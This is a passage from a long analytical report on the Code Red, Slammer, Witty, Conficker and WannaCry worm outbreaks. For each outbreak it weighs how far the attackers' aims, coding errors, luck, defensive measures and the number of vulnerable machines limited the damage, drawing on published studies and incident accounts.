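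Defenses limited the damage only partly. If the 35 percent of commerce sites that Netcraft found vulnerable in July was typical, up to two-thirds of IIS servers may already have had the patch, and without it the outbreak could have been up to three times as large. The true effect was probably smaller, because commerce sites were better maintained than office desktops. Patching during the pause made the August outbreak about a quarter smaller than July's. Moving the White House site and blocking its old address were each enough to defeat the flood, so removing just one of these measures would have changed little. With neither, the site would probably have been unreachable for days, with heavy traffic on the networks around it.

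Moore and Shannon write that the internet "dodged a bullet" and give much of the credit to luck. They mostly mean the harmless payload, the cutoff date and the fixed address, all of which the worm's author chose. Events that nobody planned did not noticeably limit the damage in July, and they made matters worse in August, when a few computers with wrong clocks brought the worm back.

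## Slammer and Witty, 2003-2004: worms faster than any human response

Code Red took most of a day to spread, which gave people a few hours to react. Slammer, in January 2003, infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000 machines but had no payload. Witty, in March 2004, reached most of its targets in about 45 minutes. It destroyed data on the machines it infected, but there were only about 12,000 of them.

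### Why Slammer was so fast

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server 2000, and a desktop version called MSDE. David Litchfield, a security researcher, found the flaw in May 2002 while testing a bank's servers, and Microsoft released a patch that summer. In *The Inside Story of SQL Slammer*, Litchfield recalls demonstrating an exploit at a conference and warning that the next big worm could use the flaw. Whoever wrote Slammer used the demonstration code as a template.

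Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. After about three minutes, the infected machines were together sending 55 million probes a second.

Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply, which often never came. Slammer could infect a machine with a single packet, the unit in which networks carry data, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its network connection allowed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts the early average at about 4,000 probes a second per machine. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (Weaver, Staniford and colleagues), a set of slides by the same group, gives a rate of about six for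 Code Red.

These figures fit the growth equation well. With r at 4,000 probes a second and N at 75,000, K is about 0.07 new infections a second per infected machine, so the number of infected machines doubles every ten seconds. The measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds would require about 88,000 vulnerable machines. That is plausible, because Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and knew they had missed some.

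### How the worm's own traffic slowed it

If 75,000 machines had each kept sending 4,000 probes a second, the total would have been 300 million a second. The actual peak was less than a fifth of that. Infected machines at the same site had to share its internet connection, and some networks failed under the load. Both effects lower r in the growth equation, and therefore K.

This saturation protected hardly anyone. The equation predicts that without it, the worm would have spread from one machine to 90 percent of the vulnerable population in a little under three minutes, so saturation delayed it by about seven minutes at most. Even at the reduced rate, the worm sent enough probes to hit each internet address once every 78 seconds on average.

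### The faulty random number generator

Slammer's random number generator, like Code Red's, contained mistakes. One constant in the formula was wrong, and the code failed to clear an old value, which distorted the results. Each copy therefore cycled through only a fraction of the internet's addresses, and many copies could never reach certain networks.

Weaver and colleagues concluded that the mistakes did not limit the spread much. Each copy, unlike those of the first Code Red, took its seed from the number of milliseconds since its machine had last started, so copies on different machines usually worked through different parts of the address space. Together they covered all of it about equally.

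Slammer's bugs did hamper the defenders. During earlier outbreaks, anyone monitoring a large block of unused addresses could list nearly all the infected machines. Many copies of Slammer never probed the monitored addresses, so nobody could compile a full list of machines to clean.

### What the traffic disrupted

Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost its data-entry terminals. According to Moore and colleagues, most of the disruption occurred because infected machines inside the affected organisations filled the local network's connection or crashed its equipment. The backbones, the large networks that carry traffic between providers, mostly kept up.

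John Kristoff, then a network operator at DePaul University, recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that a handful of infected machines made the university's internet connection essentially unusable.

South Korea had about 12 percent of the recorded victims, or some 8,800 machines, and suffered a national outage. APSTAR's *Analysis on Internet shutdown by slammer worm on Jan. 25th*, which summarises a Korean government report, describes saturated international links and overloaded domain name servers, which translate site names into numerical addresses. People whose computers were not infected also lost service.

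The worm also got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in the United States. The plant's safety display system was unavailable for nearly five hours and its process computer for more than six. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission information notice (NRC, 2003), the outages burdened the operators but did not affect the systems that control and protect the plant.

### What filtering did

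Slammer's packets all went to port 1434, which few other important services used, so operators could block it without losing much legitimate traffic. Many sites did so within an hour. The worm was released late on a Friday night in much of the United States, and Weaver and colleagues date the first substantial response to two or three hours later. At 10:11 UTC, nearly five hours after the release, Call told other network operators in *New worm / port 1434?* (2003) that the worm had grown to almost 20 percent of the traffic on one provider's network, and that the provider was now blocking the port at all its borders. Major internet providers began blocking the port by mid-morning on Saturday, according to BetaNews' *MS SQL Server Worm Cripples Internet* (2003).

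Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters went up long after the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine.

The filters did restore service, because once a site blocked the port at its border, the worm's packets no longer filled its internet connection. But an infected machine behind the filter kept flooding the local network until somebody unplugged or restarted it. As with Code Red, an unpatched machine could catch the worm again after a restart. Staff at Davis-Besse disconnected the infected server and patched it before reconnecting it.

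A filter could prevent infections if it was already in place. Kristoff says that a few networks had blocked port 1434 before the worm appeared. One was the corporate network linked to Davis-Besse, but the worm got in through a consultant's private line that connected to that network behind the firewall.

Filtering would have been much harder if the flaw had been in a busier service. Moore and colleagues cite web traffic and domain name lookups, where blocking the port might have done more harm than the worm. Port 1434 was so dispensable that some networks never removed their filters. In 2023 Kristoff found a filter still working at Northwestern University, although several weeks of monitoring on about 300 systems had detected no Slammer packets.

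### Six months with a patch

When Slammer appeared, the patch had been available for six months, but most owners of SQL servers had not installed it. Litchfield guesses, partly from security tests for clients, that nine in ten servers were unpatched before the outbreak and one in ten soon afterwards.

Neglect was only part of the reason systems went unpatched. The computer engineers at Davis-Besse did not know the patch existed. One administrator told BetaNews that Microsoft's tool for checking updates had failed to detect that the patch was missing. The security company NETSCOUT says Microsoft also issued later patches and then withdrew them, because it had trouble making one that worked on every vulnerable system.

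### If Slammer had been destructive

Moore and colleagues judged that Slammer's effects would probably have been far more severe if it had carried a malicious payload, exploited a more widespread flaw or attacked a more popular service. A payload alone could have done a lot of damage, because the worm ran with the same privileges as the database software, which would normally have let it alter or delete the databases. It could have waited ten minutes before doing so without losing many infections.

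A destructive version might have caused less congestion, since a wrecked machine stops sending packets. But operators ended the congestion by filtering the port, which would not have restored destroyed data that had no backup.

The flood of scanning traffic also exposed the worm. Moore and colleagues think that if Slammer had stopped scanning after ten minutes, identifying the attack would have taken hours or days, and some infected machines might never have been found. The worm could then have stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines until its author wanted to use them.

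Weaver and Paxson's $50 billion worst case assumed a worm that carried a highly destructive payload and attacked widely used Windows services, so the estimate doesn't separate the effects of the two. Redmond Channel Partner reports that the hypothetical worm would also overwrite the built-in software a computer needs to start up.

### Witty's destructive payload

Witty attacked security software made by Internet Security Systems (ISS), including its BlackICE firewall. The security company eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004, and ISS released a corrected version the next day. But the BlackICE release notes did not mention a security fix, according to *Analyzing the Attacker* (Weaver and Ellis, 2004), so customers had little reason to update quickly. eEye described the flaw publicly on 18 March. Somebody released Witty about 36 hours later, on the evening of 19 March, US time.

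Witty also fit into a single packet and spread as fast as each machine's connection allowed. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, call it the first widespread internet worm with a destructive payload. An infected machine sent out 20,000 copies, tried to overwrite a small, randomly chosen part of a disk, and then repeated the cycle, which eventually made the machine unusable.

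Destroying the machines a worm runs on stops its spread only if they fail about as quickly as they infect others. At the height of the Witty outbreak, infected machines sent an average of 970 packets a second. With 12,000 vulnerable machines, that gives a doubling time of about four minutes. But it took 12 hours for half the infected machines to stop sending packets, and by then the worm had long since run out of new machines to infect. Shannon and Moore think most of these machines stopped because the payload had crashed them, though filtering and repairs also played a part.

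All of Witty's victims were running security software, so they had taken more trouble over security than most computer users. Shannon and Moore conclude that relying on users to install patches had "failed spectacularly". Witty is good evidence that users can't be expected to patch within a day or two, but Slammer is better evidence against relying on patches in general, because its victims had six months to install one.

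### A small vulnerable population

Before Slammer, rarely used software seemed fairly safe from worms that scan at random. Moore and colleagues explain that attackers had seen little promise in populations of 20,000 machines or fewer, because any one probe was unlikely to find a target. They warned that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. Witty later spread through an even smaller population in roughly that time.

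A worm that probes fast enough can spread quickly even when few machines are vulnerable. Witty infected about a thirtieth as many machines as Code Red, but each one sent probes about 160 times as fast, so Witty's K was about five times as high. The small population no longer slowed the worm, but it still limited how many machines Witty could infect.

That ceiling kept the total harm low. Even if repairs and lost data had cost each victim $10,000, which is probably too high for an ordinary office computer, the total would have been $120 million, about an eighth of the estimate for WannaCry. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought Witty would have been the most damaging worm yet if it had exploited common Windows flaws (*The Witty Worm*).

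The count of Witty's victims may be somewhat low. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure points out in *Witty once more* (2004) that some machines crashed too quickly for outside observers to have much chance of seeing them, and that others sat behind firewalls that hid their traffic. He also mentions unconfirmed reports of fairly large infections inside companies. Even if the true count were several times higher, Witty would have had fewer victims than Slammer.

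### How the author released Witty

Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines within ten seconds of Witty's first packet, far too many for random scanning to have found. Witty's author must have either sent the worm to a prepared list of vulnerable machines or already controlled those machines. Weaver and Ellis favoured the second explanation, partly because a list would have been hard to compile in the short time available.

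A year later, Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found evidence for a list. They could work out the state of an infected machine's random number generator from a single packet, and then reconstruct much of what the machine had done. At one US military installation, 110 of the 135 infected machines they examined had begun sending the worm within the first ten seconds. These machines were running the ordinary worm and overwriting their own disks, so the worm's author had probably not been controlling them separately.

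Another machine, belonging to a customer of a European internet provider, was running different code. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was "Patient Zero", the computer from which the author had launched the worm, and gave its address to law enforcement. The machine had apparently worked through the list and then begun to scan at random, but a bug limited the scan to a tiny set of addresses, and it infected no computers that way.

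The list made little difference to the outcome. Starting from 110 machines instead of one saves about seven doublings, or half an hour at four minutes each. Weaver and Ellis estimated that without the list, Witty would have spread worldwide in under two hours, which would still have been too fast for most defenders to respond on a Friday night.

Kumar and colleagues speculated that the worm's author was an ISS "insider", because the author seemed to know that the base used ISS products and had written the worm so soon after the disclosure. McLellan (2005), in *analysis of the Witty worm*, called the accusation irresponsible and noted that an outsider could have identified ISS customers in many ways, such as from bounced messages on ISS's support mailing lists. The reconstruction is strong evidence of how the outbreak began but much weaker evidence of who started it.

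### The flaw in Witty's generator

Kumar and colleagues found a subtle bug in how Witty chose addresses. Its random number generator worked correctly, but the way the worm combined the numbers into addresses meant that about 10 percent of all addresses never came up and another 10 percent came up twice as often as the rest. Weaver and Ellis had earlier thought that Witty had no significant bugs, and Schneier had called it bug-free.

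This accident shows the effect of the probing rate within a single outbreak. The worm probed some addresses twice as often as ordinary ones. Of the victims it infected at those addresses in the first 75 minutes, it had reached half after about 17 minutes. At ordinary addresses, it had reached only about a third by then.

Kumar and colleagues say that the flaw protected about 10 percent of vulnerable machines from infection. The true share may be slightly lower, because 404 infected machines had addresses that the worm could not generate. Some were on the worm author's list, and others probably picked up the worm while monitoring traffic meant for other machines. The worm infected 1,409 machines in an equally large group of addresses that it probed twice as often as most, so the flaw probably prevented about 1,000 infections.

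### Verdicts on the two worms

| Limiting factor | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Decisive | Absent |
| Errors | Absent | Partial |
| Luck | Partial | Absent |
| Defense | Partial | Partial |
| Vulnerable population | Decisive | Decisive |

The conclusion about the Slammer author's aims rests on the worm's lack of a payload. That is weak evidence of what the author wanted, and Moore and colleagues found very few clues to the author's identity or motive. The worm's speed was apparently accidental, so the author may not have intended the flood of traffic that did most of the harm.

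Witty's author clearly wanted to do damage, but perhaps only to ISS or one of its customers. If so, the small number of vulnerable machines was partly a result of the author's aims. It is still a separate limit from those aims, because the same payload would have done several times more damage through a flaw in more popular software.

The number of vulnerable machines probably also determined how much damage Slammer did. More vulnerable machines would not have increased its traffic in proportion, because many links were already full. But they would have put infected machines inside many more organisations, and most of the disruption happened in organisations with infected machines.

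Slammer spread through a port that operators could safely block. This counts as luck, since there is no sign that the author chose the flaw for that reason. If the port had carried more legitimate traffic, operators would have had to either tolerate the flood or disrupt normal service, at least until they had found and disconnected the infected machines. No comparable accident noticeably reduced the damage from Witty.

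Once Slammer was loose, defenders could do almost nothing to limit how many machines it infected, but they could shorten the disruption by filtering the port it used and disconnecting infected machines. These measures overlapped, so losing one would have prolonged the outage less than losing both. With neither, the flood of traffic could have lasted for days and done several times as much damage.

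A quick response to Witty could protect only machines that the worm had not yet reached. Shannon and Moore saw hundreds of new victims on Saturday morning as people switched on their computers, and fewer on Sunday and Monday. Some owners probably avoided infection because they updated their software, or their network blocked the worm, before they next turned the machine on. Others may have installed the corrected version during the ten days before the worm's release, without knowing that it fixed a security flaw.

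## Conficker, 2008-2009: coordinated defense and an unused network

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, gave defenders several months to organize, while Slammer and Witty had spread too fast for any organized defense. It infected millions of Windows computers and turned them into a botnet, a network of remotely controlled machines, which then waited for instructions. A coalition of companies and researchers worked through 2009 to block those instructions. The worm's author never used the botnet for a major attack, but the coalition may not have been the reason.

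The fullest account of the coalition is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a lessons-learned report for the US Department of Homeland Security. It draws on interviews with 15 members, who knew what the group had done but had a stake in its success.

### The outbreak

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that affected every version of Windows then in use. It released the patch ahead of its next monthly update because attackers were already using the flaw. Conficker appeared four weeks later. For most of 20 November, a block of addresses monitored by the research institute SRI received probes from about 3,000 machines an hour, little more than the usual background from older worms. By nine the next morning the figure was 115,000.

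In January 2009 the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Some ran pirated copies of Windows, whose owners often turned updates off. A second version of the worm, released on 29 December 2008, also spread on USB drives and guessed weak passwords on shared folders, so it could infect patched machines too. Infected computers showed few symptoms because Conficker used little processing power or bandwidth.

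### How the machines looked for instructions

Older botnets took their orders from a few dozen fixed domain names, which defenders had learned to block. Conficker used names that changed daily:

1. Each infected machine used a formula to produce 250 domain names for the day. Every copy of the same version produced the same list.
2. The machine tried to contact the names on the list, looking for new code or instructions.
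3. To reach the whole botnet, the author had to register only one of that day's names.
4. Encryption prevented anyone else who registered a name from giving the machines orders.

Every copy of the first Code Red had also produced the same list, but by mistake, because the seed was fixed. Conficker's author needed the lists to match, so researchers who worked out the formula from the worm's code could calculate the domain names for any future date and register them first.

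The defenders pointed the domain names they registered at their own servers, a technique called sinkholing. An infected machine that contacted a sinkhole received no commands, but the server recorded the machine's address. CAIDA notes that sinkholing also let researchers measure the worm's spread.

Registering a single domain name stopped WannaCry in 2017. Defenders against Conficker had to register or block every name on each day's list, because its author could use any name they missed to reach infected machines.

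### Moves and countermoves

A few months earlier, the security firm FireEye had tried this against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye registered Srizbi's domain names for about two weeks but could not afford to continue, and the botnet's owners regained control.

Cost was therefore an early concern with Conficker. In late January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that ran the .biz ending, to block the worm's names. Neustar asked ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system, to waive its registration fees, and ICANN agreed. Security researchers, law enforcement officers and the companies that ran the main endings met at a conference in Atlanta on 3 and 4 February. China's registry soon agreed to block the names ending in .cn. When the Conficker Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered all the worm's names for the next ten days.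 Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest.

The worm's author responded within days. A version found on 16 February could receive updates without contacting a listed domain. Researchers identified version C around the end of the month. From 1 April, it generated 50,000 domain names a day with more than 100 different endings, most of them country codes. *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) describes how infected machines could also pass new code directly to each other.

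To update older versions of the worm to version C, its author still had to get past the group's blocks. Some machines received version C on 5 March, and SRI International suspected that it had come through one of the daily names. The group then failed to register one name on 10 March and another on 17 March. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one passage and three in another, which would make sense if the 5 March update also came through a missed name. At 250 names a day, the defenders had at least 12,000 to cover between their announcement and the end of March. The two or three they missed helped the worm's author move nearly a million machines to version C.

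The longer list made the author's job harder too. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so one registered name would reach about 1 percent of the machines that day. If the machines chose names at random, the author needed about 70 names to reach half of them, since 1 − 0.99⁷⁰ is roughly 0.5. But defenders who blocked 99 percent of the list would still leave 500 names open, far more than those 70.

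ICANN and the group had less than a month to contact more than 100 national registries, and most of them cooperated. Television and newspapers treated 1 April as the date of a possible attack, but no attack came. The Rendon Group reports that the defenders blocked every domain name that day, although a few registries had objected that the request would break local rules.

On 7 April the author bypassed the domain names and sent out another version over the direct connections between machines. It installed a spam-sending program and a fake antivirus product that tried to frighten people into paying. It deleted itself on 3 May and left version C in place, which suggested to some researchers that the author had rented out the botnet for a month. The Rendon Group found no sign of later updates or instructions.

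*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake antivirus for $50 to $100. In 2011 police in several countries arrested people linked to the $72 million fraud. Conficker can account for only part of these sales, because version C ran on about a million machines and nearly every owner would have had to buy the software for Conficker to account for them all.

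### Control without cleanup

Nearly all the members interviewed thought the group had achieved its main aim of keeping the author from controlling the botnet. This was true of most of the machines, which still had version A or B and depended on the daily domain names. It was less true of machines with version C, because blocking domain names could not stop them from exchanging code with each other, and the author had shown in April that this channel worked.

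Some members of the Conficker Working Group called the effort to clean infected machines an "absolute failure". Sinkholing left the worm in place, and it kept spreading without instructions. In May 2009 the security firm Symantec estimated that it was infecting 50,000 machines a day, some for the second time.

Estimates of Conficker's peak run as high as 15 million machines. The counts are rough because one computer can appear under several addresses over time, and several computers may share an address. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* gives a figure for spring 2010, a year after the April 2009 scare.

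| Date | Infections | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2008 | 1 to 1.5 million computers | The Rendon Group, citing SRI |
| Late 2009, versions A and B | 5 to 13 million computers | The Rendon Group |
| Late 2009, version C | 300,000 to 400,000 addresses | The Rendon Group |
| Spring 2010 | Well over 6 million computers | Dark Reading |
| 2014 | Nearly 1 million computers | Asghari and colleagues |

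Asghari and colleagues analysed almost six years of sinkhole records from 62 countries. In most countries, infections peaked around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. Infections then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country. At that rate, a peak of 6 million infections would have shrunk to about a million by September 2014, which matches the later count.

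Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Two North American providers reported that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so the owners of infected machines seem to have replaced their computers later than most people.

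Software piracy explained much more of the difference in infection rates between countries. Among users of the vulnerable Windows versions, the peak infection rate was about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy rates as in countries with low ones, after allowing for their general level of computer development.

Conficker infected some computers in sensitive places, including the British defence ministry, the French and German armed forces, and hospitals, where it infected machines connected to medical equipment. CyOTE's *Precursor Analysis* (2025) examines an infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany in 2016, more than seven years after the patch.

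Many members of the defense effort were volunteers who worked nights and weekends, and several described burnout. One thought that Zeus, another piece of criminal malware, had grown so large partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

### Deterrence and unwanted attention

The botnet may have gone unused because using it had become too dangerous for its owners. With this kind of deterrence, the worm can still spread and carry a harmful payload, but its author decides that the likely punishment outweighs the gain.

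A larger botnet is worth more to a criminal but also attracts more police attention. Halstead and Righetti argue that a worm with many victims brings international pressure on the country where its creators live. It may also infect computers in that country, whose police might otherwise have left the creators alone. According to Halstead and Righetti, Conficker spread further than the Ukrainian criminal group behind it had intended and became "too hot to use".

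Other criminals have reacted to this kind of pressure. Halstead and Righetti discuss two ransomware groups, neither of which used a worm. They say that one, BlackMatter, avoids certain sectors for fear of the consequences. They also describe how Russia, which rarely prosecutes such groups, arrested members of the other, DarkSide, after its attack on an American fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident.

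Conficker's own code may reflect the same caution. Version A checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, and some analysts inferred that the author wanted to avoid breaking local law. But version B, released five weeks later when the worm was already spreading widely, dropped the check.

People who followed the outbreak disagreed about why the botnet was never fully used. SecurityBrief UK reports that David Harley of the security firm ESET wondered whether it had received too much media attention. According to The Register (2010), Rodney Joffe of Neustar, who later led the working group, dismissed the idea that Conficker was a failed experiment, perhaps one too successful to be useful. In *What we’ve learned from 10 years of the Conficker mystery*, F-Secure, which belonged to the group, credits the industry's response with preventing full use of the botnet.

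### Blocked or scared off?

The author's behaviour changed over time, and neither explanation fits all of it.

Version A began checking its daily domain names on 26 November 2008. The working group did not yet exist, and for the next ten weeks nobody blocked the names systematically, although a few researchers registered some by hand. The worm also got little press coverage before January. During those ten weeks, the worm's author could have sent a destructive payload to more than a million machines, but did not. Perhaps the author was waiting for the botnet to grow, or had only planned to rent it out.

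The reward and the public announcement came on 12 February, but Conficker's author kept releasing new versions until early April, so the author clearly still wanted control and was not easily frightened. Blocking therefore explains the limited damage in this period better than deterrence does. It kept most of the botnet on the old versions, so the April fraud reached about a million machines instead of several million.

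Blocking is the weaker explanation for why the network went unused after April. The author had a working channel to several hundred thousand version C machines, and the group could not close it. That was more machines than Code Red or Slammer had infected, and enough for spam, fraud or flooding websites. Members of the group admitted that a determined author would eventually find a gap in the blocks on the older versions, and some national registries stopped cooperating. Yet the author does not seem to have tried again.

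Deterrence would explain this silence. According to Asghari and colleagues, police stepped up their search for the author because of the fake antivirus, so the risk of being caught rose at about the time the author stopped. But the author may have been paid, or moved on to easier work. The group's work made both deterrence and a move to easier work more likely, because it drew attention to the botnet and made it harder to use. One member thought the group might have deterred the author just by making the job harder.

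Testimony from Conficker's authors or seized messages could settle the question. Registration records would also help, since repeated attempts to obtain the daily domain names after April 2009 would suggest that the authors still wanted to use the network but were blocked. No such evidence is public. In *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*, Cluley believed that the reward had never been paid and that the authors were still free. Halstead and Righetti's account of the group's motives is plausible, but there are no known statements from the group to check it against.

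### How much each factor mattered

The decisive limit on Conficker's damage was its author's lack of interest in destruction. The worm could install any program its author chose, and an order to erase files during the first ten weeks would have met almost no organised resistance. This conclusion does not depend on deterrence, which probably contributed only later. Deterrence is also a less dependable limit, because it works only on an author who has something to lose and believes arrest is possible. Whether an AI system could be deterred in this way is a separate question.

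Defense was probably decisive too. Without the October patch, about three times as many Windows machines would have been vulnerable to the worm's main method of attack, if Qualys's estimate was right. Without the working group, the author could have rented out all the infected machines instead of a fraction of them, and for longer than a month. It is fairly well established that the group limited fraud, but not that it prevented a major attack, because there is no good evidence that the author ever attempted one.

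Errors in Conficker's code did little to limit the outbreak. Version A relied on an outside website for data on where IP addresses were located, and researchers may have slowed the worm slightly by cutting off access, but version B carried its own copy of the data. The Honeynet Project's *KYE Conficker* originally described flaws that others could have used to attack the worm. The working group asked for part of that paper to be withheld, and the flaws did not noticeably limit the worm's spread.

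Luck did not significantly limit Conficker's damage. The Atlanta conference happened to bring the right people together at a useful moment, but many of them already knew each other and had begun to coordinate in January. The number of vulnerable machines was at most a partial limit. The worm apparently ran out of machines to infect around the end of 2010, but patches and firewalls, which count as defense, had protected many others. Before the patch, every version of Windows then in use had the flaw, so a flaw in some other program could hardly have exposed many more machines.

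## WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017: one leaked exploit, two outcomes

In 2017 two worms destroyed data on a large scale, which Conficker's author had never done despite controlling a network of millions of computers. WannaCry appeared on 12 May, encrypted the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded a ransom. NotPetya appeared on 27 June, wiped computers across Ukraine and shut down operations at several of the world's largest companies.

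Both worms used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the Windows service that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had apparently developed it for spying. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, giving anyone a kind of tool that few attackers can build. WannaCry appeared about eight weeks after the patch, and NotPetya appeared 15 weeks after it. The two worms are less alike than the two versions of Code Red, because they also entered networks in different ways and carried different payloads.

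### WannaCry's first seven hours

A machine infected with WannaCry encrypted its own files and displayed a demand for $300 in bitcoin. It also attacked other machines on the local network and at random internet addresses, and could infect them without anyone opening an email. Inside an office, it could spread too fast for staff to intervene. *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?* (Nguyen, Alain and Francois, 2024) reports up to 16 new infections within 100 seconds on a laboratory network.

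The outbreak began at about 08:00 UTC on a Friday. Halstead and Righetti put the number of infections at about 230,000 within roughly seven hours, which is hard to reconcile with the worm's estimated speed. They take a doubling time of about 1.2 hours from *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022), in which Chernikova and colleagues fitted an epidemic model to WannaCry traffic logs. At that rate, infections would double just under six times in seven hours, so the worm would have needed about 4,000 infected machines at the start. To reach 230,000 from one machine, it would have had to double every 24 minutes. Perhaps it grew quickly at first and then slowed, because it could spread through one office in minutes but took longer to find the next. Columbia SIPA (2022), in a teaching case on NotPetya, gives WannaCry a top speed of 10,000 computers an hour, which would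 mean at most 70,000 infections in seven hours.

Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, had taken that week off. He described the day in a blog post, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), under his pseudonym, MalwareTech. At about 2:30 pm British time, he came home from lunch and found reports of ransomware at hospitals across the country. He obtained a copy of the worm, ran it on a test machine and saw it look up an unregistered domain name, which he registered at once.

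Every new copy of WannaCry tried to contact the domain before doing anything else and quit if it got an answer, so Hutchins's registration stopped the worm from encrypting files on any more machines that could reach the domain. When he registered it, he assumed it was meant for a server that would control the infected machines. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year to count and warn victims, as the defenders against Conficker had done.

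Hutchins took hours to find this out. An analyst at another company could not get the worm to run and did not know why. At about 6:30 pm, a colleague misread the code and told Hutchins that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just posted the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm twice to check. Nothing happened while the domain was reachable, but the worm encrypted his test files when he blocked the connection.

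Neino (2017) later gave a slightly different account in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*. He said the team registered the domain at about 10 am US Eastern time, after spotting what looked like a mechanism to avoid detection. Hutchins's account, written the day after the registration, is probably the better guide to what he thought at the time. Neither man says that anyone knew the registration would stop the worm.

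### Why the worm had a kill switch

Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to hide from researchers, who often run malware in a sandbox, an isolated test system. Some sandboxes answer every domain lookup, even for names that don't exist, so malware can look up a nonsense name and quit if it gets an answer. Necurs, another piece of malware, looks up five random names for this purpose. WannaCry always used the same name, so once Hutchins had registered it, every copy that reached it quit as if it were in a sandbox.

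WannaCry's developers may instead have wanted a way to stop the worm from spreading. Halstead and Righetti think this is possible, since a domain that the developers could register at any time would have given them more control over the spread. But any analyst who read the code could register the domain first, and it would have been strange to leave such a control unprotected. Sophos, a security company, mentions both explanations and considers the sandbox check more likely.

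In IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*, Maor Hizkiev of the software company Datto says the worm's creators made their biggest mistake by releasing it without owning the kill-switch domain. Owning the domain would have kept others from using it, as long as the creators made sure it never answered.

A third suggestion is that the worm got out before it was ready. Hutchins told the podcast Darknet Diaries in 2025 that many signs in the code suggested it was unfinished. Symantec found that an earlier version, used in an attack in February 2017, was almost identical but spread with stolen passwords, so the developers had added EternalBlue within about a month of the leak. According to IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'*, analysts at Recorded Future thought the developers had planned a smaller attack and were unprepared for a worldwide one. An early release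 would explain why the check was so crude, but not its purpose.

The sandbox explanation fits the code best, though WannaCry's developers have never explained the kill switch. That explanation implies the kill switch was a mistake, but if the developers wanted a way to stop the worm, their own aims were part of what limited the damage.

The kill switch also had to be kept online. Attackers flooded Kryptos Logic's servers with traffic, some of it from the large Mirai botnet, and if the servers had failed, the worm would have started encrypting again. Some internet providers and firewall operators may have blocked the domain, mistaking it for part of the attack, which would have exposed the machines they meant to protect. Within days somebody released copies with a different domain, and anyone who could make that change could also have removed the check. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017)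 reports that the company registered one of the new domains on 15 May and saw about one connection a second.

### How many infections it prevented

Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated that the kill switch had averted 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". This total could count the same computer many times, though people have often read it as a number of computers. When the worm reached an unpatched machine after the kill-switch domain was registered, the new copy contacted the domain and quit. The machine stayed unpatched, so the next attack produced another contact. Machines infected before the registration contacted the domain every time they restarted, which Kryptos Logic assumed happened one to three times a day.

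The same post lists about 727,000 internet addresses that probably belonged to victims. If each address had one machine behind it, and each machine contacted the domain one and a half times a day for two weeks, the domain would have received 15.3 million contacts. Repeat contacts alone could therefore account for the whole estimate.

Addresses are as rough a guide to the number of machines here as they were for Conficker, and the true number of machines may have been well above 727,000. Kryptos Logic saw some addresses send thousands of requests a day. One organisation accounted for close to 150,000 contacts, which Kryptos Logic guessed came from at least 15,000 machines. It estimated that the worm had reached 2 to 3 million machines without harming their files.

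A count from the first week supports the lower figures. *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (MalwareTech, 2017) gives 416,989 connections to the domain by 19 May, excluding visits from web browsers. If this was the total number of connections, at least 13 million of the 14 to 16 million must have come in the second week. The figure is more likely the number of distinct addresses, which would fit well with the 727,000 addresses a week later.

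| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 230,000 | Machines infected in the first seven hours | Halstead and Righetti |
| 416,989 | Connections to the domain by 19 May | MalwareTech |
| 727,000 | Addresses of likely victims over two weeks | Kryptos Logic |
| 2 to 3 million | Machines reached but not encrypted over two weeks | Kryptos Logic |
| 14 to 16 million | Averted infections and reinfections over two weeks | Kryptos Logic |
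| 10 to 15 million | Machines protected in the first month, at a minimum | Neino |

In June, Neino testified that between 1 and 2 million machines had been hit before the registration, up from the few hundred thousand in the company's own post. He said only that the new figure came from sampled data.

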